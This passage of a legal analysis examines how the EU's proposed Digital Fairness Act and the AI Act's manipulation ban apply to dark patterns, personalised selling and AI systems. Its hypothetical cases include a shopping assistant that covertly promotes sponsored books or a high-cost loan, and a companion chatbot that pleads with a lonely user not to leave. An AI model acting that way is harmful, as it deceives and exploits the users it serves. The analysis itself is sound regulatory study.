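The rules on personalisation are more relevant to AI, but weaker. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health information. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, which was part of the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment.

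The AI Act guidelines describe a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions. Because of the omission, Article 12 would not prohibit such a system if it targets adults and avoids sensitive data. An authority could still try to apply the general ban on manipulative interfaces, but it would have to prove the manipulation.

### Who would investigate, and what it could cost

The change from a directive to a regulation is mainly about enforcement. The Commission wants to investigate the largest cross-border cases itself, under a companion proposal for a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, but it can enforce only rules that apply directly. It now coordinates national authorities and depends on them to impose fines, which is why the actions against Shein and Temu began with a shared list of complaints.

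The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in the cases it takes over. The maximum national fine in coordinated cases would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had an annual turnover of €10 billion, with €500 million of it in the countries concerned, a national authority might be limited to €20 million, while the Commission could impose up to €600 million. The AI Act's maximum for the same company is €700 million, so consumer law would lose most of its disadvantage as a deterrent.

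Companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). This matters for shops that ship from abroad and have no European office.

Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force. Even if the legislators accepted the text unchanged this month, companies would have until the end of 2027 to comply.

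### Do the new rules go far enough?

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), supports the blacklist but mainly objects that Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended.

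She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, and people who answer consultations are not typical users. The experiments on defaults are a better argument. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns, so many would presumably leave autoplay on just because it was already on.

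Some evidence also supports the Commission. The screen-time tool that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested reduced use, so an off switch can help people who know they have a problem, though it will do less for people who don't realize they have one.

Much would depend on how companies build the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made a choice meant to protect people hard to use, and the annoyance this caused became an argument against privacy law. Article 29 would give authorities grounds to act against a deliberately awkward switch, but they also had rules against awkward cookie banners, and 61% of the EU banners in the 2025 audit still made refusing harder than accepting.

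Her legal objection is more serious. Some features under Article 17 may be manipulative enough to breach the general ban in Article 10, and the text is unclear on whether an off switch would then make them lawful. If it did, a company could defend a manipulative feed by pointing to a setting that few people use. The legislators could fix this by adding a sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 is no defence under Article 10.

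Before the proposal, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for an even broader ban on design that structurally subordinates users' autonomy to a company's commercial interests. Such a ban would target the business model behind a feed, but it would be very difficult to apply because almost every shop arranges its goods in its own interest. The Commission's list of specific tricks is less ambitious, but companies can tell from it what to remove.

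### Does the EU need new rules at all?

Industry mainly argues that manipulation is already illegal and that the EU should enforce the laws it has. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, an article from the European Policy Centre think tank, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made this argument in the public consultation, but grants it only "surface appeal". SMEunited, which represents small businesses, agrees with the large platforms. It argues in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that Europe "does not lack rules, notably on dark patterns", and that new ones will burden honest traders while rogue sellers outside the EU ignore them.

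Three retail associations make the same argument in another press release on EUbusiness. They cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate for dealing with dark patterns and recommended better enforcement with targeted adjustments.

They are right about much of the law. Since 2005, the UCPD has prohibited false claims that an offer is about to end, and the Dutch fine shows that an authority can use it against misleading timers. But the audits show that the law has not made such tricks rare. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that the practices spread while regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. On her account, the blacklist itself helps enforcement by shortening each case.

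*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), adds that the DSA and the AI Act have a limited scope and that consumer law is the safety net. This is convincing for the AI Act, since most ordinary dark patterns fail at least one of the ban's conditions.

The business groups also say they would welcome stronger enforcement across borders, and the retailers accept a larger role for the Commission if its powers are clear and proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with their opposition to the DFA, because the Commission can take on that role only if the rules become a regulation. They could consistently support converting the UCPD into a regulation, giving the Commission its powers and dropping most of the new obligations. This smaller reform would be defensible, although authorities would still have to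 argue about unfairness case by case.

The costs to honest traders are probably uneven. A shop that tells the truth about its stock has no false warnings to remove, but it may still need legal advice, renewal reminders and a new cancellation page. These costs will be a greater burden for a craftsperson with a small web shop than for Amazon. The retailers also object to strict new limits on price comparisons, which have little to do with manipulation by AI.

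*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), a press release from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, raises a more specific problem. It complains of an "enforcement maze" in which consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities would all have some say over AI chatbots and agents. The criticism is fair, because a companion app that misuses personal data to keep people talking could fall under all three, and possibly the AI Office as well if the app's maker also built the underlying model. Overlap gives users more chances of a remedy, but it can also let each authority wait for another to act.

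CCIA Europe also warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. Legislators should be able to write an exception for genuine security messages, but they would need to word it carefully so that a company couldn't present an advertisement for its paid security service as a warning.

### Who counts as vulnerable

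The sharpest disagreement is about vulnerable consumers. When a practice affects an identifiable vulnerable group, the UCPD lets authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. It ties vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity. The DFA would replace infirmity with disability and add any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment.

Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. CCIA Europe finds the new test vague. Peters says it could cover addiction and financial distress, and that services might have to monitor users and process sensitive information to find out who is vulnerable, contrary to the GDPR's principle that companies should collect as little data as they can. Domínguez de Olazábal has nearly the opposite worry. She argues that tiredness, loneliness or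 money worries can change how anyone responds to selling, and that companies already observe and adapt to such weaknesses. A test that requires a grave circumstance may leave many of these people out.

The industry's objection is weaker than it sounds because the UCPD has required traders to consider reasonably foreseeable vulnerabilities for two decades. The proposal's articles on personalised advertising and pricing also state that traders need not process additional personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The proposal is less clear about companies that have already collected such data. If a companion app's records show that a user is isolated and in debt, its maker can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the vulnerability.

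The DFA could therefore give adults who are lonely but not otherwise disadvantaged more protection than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which does not treat loneliness as a protected vulnerability, but only against commercial practices. An authority would have to show that the loneliness was grave enough to impair the person's judgment and that the app used it to sell something or to keep the person using the service, but would not have to prove significant harm.

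## Whether the harm is large enough for the ban to apply

The ban applies only to manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and manipulative selling usually costs each customer little. A ruinous loan or a child's chronic lack of sleep may be serious enough. Whether the ban covers cheaper purchases depends on whether an authority can add up small losses across many people, and the Act is unclear on this.

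### How the European Commission judges harm

Under Recital 29, significant harms include "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on people's health or finances. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give more detail. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury, but bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor to count. Financial harm can include lost money, economic instability or exclusion from financial services. Psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up for a long time before anyone notices.

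One type of harm can also lead to another. In one of the Commission's examples, addictive design makes people anxious or depressed, and the distress then keeps them awake. The Commission wants authorities to consider such effects together, so a case that looks weak when each type of harm is considered separately may be stronger as a whole.

To decide whether a harm is significant, the Commission suggests considering:

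- how severe the harm is, judging by objective and observable effects
- the context, including the existing situation, and the cumulative effect of repeated actions
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it

The Commission attaches no number to any of these factors, so authorities have to judge each case on its facts and companies cannot look up a safe limit. A loss of €400 may only annoy someone with savings, but it may leave someone who has €500 until the end of the month unable to pay the rent. Short-lived and reversible effects count for less unless they occur frequently, which matters for apps that people open every day.

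The Commission derives the factors by analogy from other EU laws. It cites two Court of Justice judgments on nature conservation. *Waddenvereniging* (2004) was about cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, and *Sweetman* (2013) was about a road across a protected limestone pavement near Galway. Such cases obviously raise concerns about lasting and cumulative damage, but they offer little help in deciding how much money a shopper must lose for the ban to apply.

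Benefits can offset harm. The Commission accepts that a chatbot may cause stress while helping someone stop smoking, because the health gain outweighs the stress. A shop could try a similar argument if customers liked what it had manipulated them into buying. Its argument is weaker because the smoker wanted to quit, while the customer may never have wanted the product.

### What consumer law asks instead

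The UCPD has no harm threshold, so a false stock warning that is likely to persuade people to buy a €30 jumper breaks the law even if every buyer is happy with it. The test is also not statistical, so the authority need not show that a certain percentage of customers were misled.

An authority applying the ban would still have to show that the purchases did significant harm or were reasonably likely to. A few screenshots and the shop's stock records can prove that a warning was false, but the authority may need bank statements, medical evidence or the company's own research to prove harm. It also has to consider what else could have caused the harm.

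### Can small losses add up?

Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons", but it is unclear whether small losses to a million people amount to significant harm to a group.

The best argument for combining small harms to many people is that the word "group" would otherwise be nearly redundant. If at least one member had to suffer significant harm individually, that member's harm would already be enough for the ban to apply. The number of people affected is also one of the Commission's factors, and authorities should look at systemic and indirect effects as well as direct ones. If harms were not combined, a company could use software to take a little from each of millions of people and stay below the threshold indefinitely.

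However, the Commission requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. The history of the wording also suggests that the reference to groups has a narrower purpose. The European Parliament's text of June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), already referred to distorting the behaviour of a group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Parliament's amendments extended the ban to groups to prevent discriminatory effects. An AI system that steers an ethnic minority towards worse insurance could harm that minority as a group, whereas people who buy the same jumper have little else in common.

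Adding up losses across users would also make the threshold depend on the size of the company. A village shop and a large marketplace could show the same false warning for the same product, and only the marketplace would breach the ban. A service with hundreds of millions of users could pass almost any threshold by costing each of them a few cents. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, but that can describe one person's repeated losses as well as losses added up across people.

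Unlike Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) mentions harm to the person or another person, but not to a group. If authorities could add up losses only under Article 5(1)(a), children and people in poverty would in this respect have less protection than everyone else. The European Commission avoids this by reading the two provisions consistently and considering wider harms under both. The Commission doesn't say that trivial losses become significant when there are enough of them.

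The conservation judgments are of little help on this point. Several small losses of land all damage the same nature reserve, but small losses to a million shoppers come out of separate bank accounts.

The most plausible reading is that a larger number of victims makes a harm more serious, but only if the harm already matters to each victim. A loss of €300 might then be significant if it affected 100,000 people but not if it affected one, while a loss of a few cents would never be significant, however many people it affected. This reading fits the guidelines better than ignoring the number of victims or always counting it, although the Court of Justice could interpret the text differently.

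The number of users can also matter without adding their harms together. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and each faces a one in 10,000 risk of serious harm. The harm is unlikely for any particular user, but about 100 people will probably suffer it. The Commission's well-being chatbot example supports treating this harm as reasonably likely, because the Commission considers it enough that certain users will follow the dangerous advice. The authority would also have to show that manipulation caused the harm, and whether the company could have foreseen and prevented it would count too. Those conditions help answer a company's possible objection that almost any popular product will hurt somebody. The argument from the number of users is more promising for companion apps than for jumpers, because no jumper buyer loses more than €30.

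### How much people lose on average

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment for the DFA estimates the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. This is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. An earlier European Commission estimate put the financial harm from problems online at €7.9 billion a year or more (about €18 per resident), excluding lost time and mental harm. The first figure is the losses new rules could prevent and the second is the total financial harm, so the difference between them does not measure the value of lost time.

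These average losses are too small to count as significant harm, but they don't show that significant harm is rare, because losses are rarely spread evenly. If 10% of residents bore the whole €13.7 billion, they would lose about €300 each per year. If 1% bore it, they would lose about €3,000 each, which would be serious for many households.

The total is also weak evidence about any one breach of the ban. An authority has to show that a particular AI system is likely to do significant harm, but the total includes losses caused by many traders, and some of their practices involve no AI. Even supporters of adding up losses would not combine losses from unrelated companies.

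In the Amazon Prime settlement, the FTC announced $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers affected by unwanted sign-ups or delayed cancellations, an average of about $43 each. The case did not depend on AI.

The actual payments are likely to vary more. According to the FTC's refund page, Amazon initially paid eligible customers up to $51 each and had paid more than $845 million by September 2026. A revised order raised the maximum to $200 and extended the payments to April 2027. If every payment up to September was within the $51 limit, at least 16.5 million people had received one. If no one else received a refund, the full $1.5 billion would average about $91 per person.

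A refund can also be smaller than the loss. Someone who unknowingly paid for Prime for several years may have lost much more than $200. Customers who used more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period get no refund, presumably because they got some value from the subscription. Still, both averages suggest that a typical subscription trap costs each customer too little to count as significant harm on its own, even when the total across customers is large enough for a record settlement.

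### Five cases

The table applies the ban to five hypothetical cases, one of them in two versions. "Disputed" means an authority could reasonably decide either way, because the law is unclear or the evidence is incomplete. The last column includes the causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm. The entries are analytical judgments, not rulings, and a small change in the facts could alter several of them.

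| Case | AI system | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Material distortion | Changed decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded fake countdown timer | Not met | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Not met |
| Subscription trap with offers chosen by a learning system | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Engagement-ranked feed used heavily by a 14-year-old | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
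| Shopping assistant that covertly promotes a $7 book | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Same assistant promoting a high-cost loan | Met | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Met |
| Companion app that pleads with a lonely adult not to leave | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Disputed |

For the timer, the entries after the first column show how an authority might judge the same trick if an AI system used it.

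The significant harm condition most often keeps these cases outside the ban. The timer and the book do not cause such harm, and it is disputed whether the subscription, the feed and the companion app do. The requirement that an AI system be involved excludes only the timer. Other examples would give a different count, but the book clearly shows why the harm condition matters, because it is the only condition the book fails.

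### The timer and the subscription

Suppose a clothing shop puts a hand-coded timer that restarts every midnight next to a €30 jumper. The ban would not apply because the timer is not an AI system. The harm may also be too small, since it is uncertain how many customers would buy because of the timer, and those who did would lose little.

Ruohonen and colleagues consider false timers relatively easy to reason about because they involve real or potential financial harm, unlike designs that harm only people's autonomy or privacy. This helps a shop that uses false timers stay outside the ban, because anyone can see how small the loss is.

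The shop would come close to a breach only if it let a model set the deadline and sold something far more costly than a jumper. The ban could apply, for example, if a lender's model generated false warnings to applicants that an expensive loan offer would expire in ten minutes. Article 5(1)(b) would not cover the original timer either, because it also requires an AI system.

The subscription is harder to judge. Suppose a streaming service offers a free trial, hides the later charge of €15 a month, and makes cancelling laborious. A learning system chooses which offer each visitor sees. In the identity theft experiment, even mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who kept a similar service, so the streaming service seems likely to distort visitors' behaviour and change their decisions.

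The service could argue that people wrote the misleading terms and designed the cancellation process, while the AI system only chose between honest discounts. On those facts, the system would not have used the deceptive technique. The argument would fail if the system also chose how to describe the renewal and learned that the vaguest description kept the most customers.

A customer who fails to notice the charge loses €180 in a year and €1,080 in six years. Most people could afford this, but someone who is already overdrawn might miss other payments as a result. The authority would have a stronger case if the product were an investment tip service at €200 a month, because the customer would lose €2,400 in the first year, before any losses from following the tips.

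Article 5(1)(b) could apply if the system directed the trap at people in heavy debt. Accidental bias would not automatically be enough, but the European Commission would treat a company as exploiting these people if the company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them, knew that significant harm was reasonably likely and did nothing to correct it. A company that finds such a pattern in its data can therefore greatly reduce its legal risk by fixing it.

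### The 14-year-old's feed

A 14-year-old spends four hours a night on a video app that ranks videos by her predicted watch time. She sleeps badly and is falling behind at school. This case clearly meets only one of the ban's conditions, the use of an AI system.

Manipulation by the ranking is as hard to establish for a teenager as for an adult. Ruohonen and colleagues note that many Europeans see recommender systems as manipulative, but that this does not prove the systems manipulate them. The company's own tests would be stronger evidence if, for example, they showed that a change had kept teenagers watching longer while more of them said they wanted to stop.

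The platform could also argue that scrolling involves no decision. But the Commission's explanation of material distortion is broader than the wording of Article 5(1)(a), because it covers causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision" that they otherwise would not have. If a court accepted that explanation, the authority would not have to identify a separate decision for every extra video.

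Article 5(1)(b) is more likely to apply because the user is a child. It mentions neither a changed decision nor a manipulative technique. The Commission also says that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and recommends precaution when the evidence is uncertain. Its examples of serious harm include anxiety, depression and eating disorders in young users whom an AI system keeps dependent on a service.

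But the authority would have to show that the system exploits her age. If the platform ranks videos in the same way for 14-year-olds and 40-year-olds, the company can argue that the design works on everyone, and the Commission's test would then give precedence to Article 5(1)(a). If the company instead trains a separate model on teenagers, finds that late-night notifications about their friends reliably bring them back, and sends these notifications to minors anyway, the link to age is much clearer and Article 5(1)(b) probably takes precedence.

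It would still be difficult to prove that the app caused the harm. The Commission supports its examples partly with a 2020 meta-analysis of the association between adolescents' social media use and depressive symptoms. Such an association could arise because social media makes teenagers unhappy or because unhappy teenagers use it more. The authority would also have to consider this girl's school, family and any earlier illness. Her lost sleep might be easier to link to the app than depression would be, because the app's records show when she was watching.

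### From a $7 book to a loan

In the next case, publishers pay an online shop to promote their books. The shop instructs its shopping assistant to favour these books and to hide that it does so. A customer asks for a good crime novel and buys a sponsored one for $7.

The shop uses an AI system and has deliberately chosen a covert technique. According to the Commission, making an informed decision includes knowing how an AI system may affect one's behaviour. A customer who does not know that the assistant is trying to sell them something lacks this knowledge. The e-book experiment, which included an assistant that hid its intent, is good evidence that the shop's assistant distorts customers' behaviour and changes their decisions.

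The case fails because the customer has lost at most $7 and may enjoy the novel. Even a reader who bought a bad book every week would lose only $364 a year, and might well stop asking the assistant after the third one. A larger number of victims would strengthen an authority's case only if the authority could add their losses together.

Now suppose a lender uses the same technique. A customer asks how to pay for a car repair, and the assistant steers him towards a €2,000 loan that costs another €1,400 in interest and fees over two years. He has to repay about €142 a month but has only €100 left after rent and food, so he will probably have to default or borrow again. This harm could well be significant even for a single borrower.

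The evidence of influence is weaker, however. People may follow an assistant's advice about a novel without trusting it on debt, and the Google DeepMind study found that chatbots' effects differed between subjects. The authority needs to show only that a distorted decision was likely. It might do so by comparing customers who spoke to the assistant with similar customers who didn't. If his bank had already refused him a cheaper loan, the lender could argue that he would have taken this loan anyway.

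Article 5(1)(b) would be the better basis for applying the ban if the assistant targeted people because they were heavily indebted or unemployed. Disclosing the sponsorship would then do little to help the lender, because the provision does not depend on concealment. The lender could still lawfully offer loans to people on low incomes if the loans complied with EU law and were designed to support them.

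Changing the product from books to loans moves this case from clearly outside the ban to very near it, even though the lender could use the same model and almost the same instructions as the bookshop. A company that sells assistants to other businesses therefore cannot judge the legal risk from the technique alone, and may need stricter safeguards for financial products than for books.

### The companion app

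Suppose a lonely adult says goodnight to a companion app, the character begs him to stay, and he talks for another ten minutes. The app has changed his decision if he would otherwise have left, which is plausible given the farewell experiments. But the technique might not count as purposeful if the company neither wrote the plea nor rewarded the chatbot for keeping users online. It is also unclear whether an emotional appeal appreciably impairs his ability to decide if he recognises it and gives in anyway.

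If it happens every night, the user loses about 61 hours a year. That would still be a weak case for significant harm if he enjoyed the conversations and slept normally. The case becomes much stronger if he grows dependent on the app, gives up his friends or starts to think about suicide.

Article 5(1)(b) does not protect a user on the basis of loneliness alone. It could protect a child, or an adult with a long-term mental illness that counts as a disability, but the authority would have to show that the app exploited vulnerabilities arising from the person's age or disability, not just that the person used it.

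A few changes to the app could bring the original case within the ban. The company might tune the chatbot to increase nightly use, or let it tell users that their friends do not really understand them. Once its own data showed that some users were becoming isolated or unable to stop, the company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. It would also struggle to argue that removing the pleas or having the chatbot encourage heavy users to take breaks was not feasible, since at least one companion app already operates without manipulative farewells.
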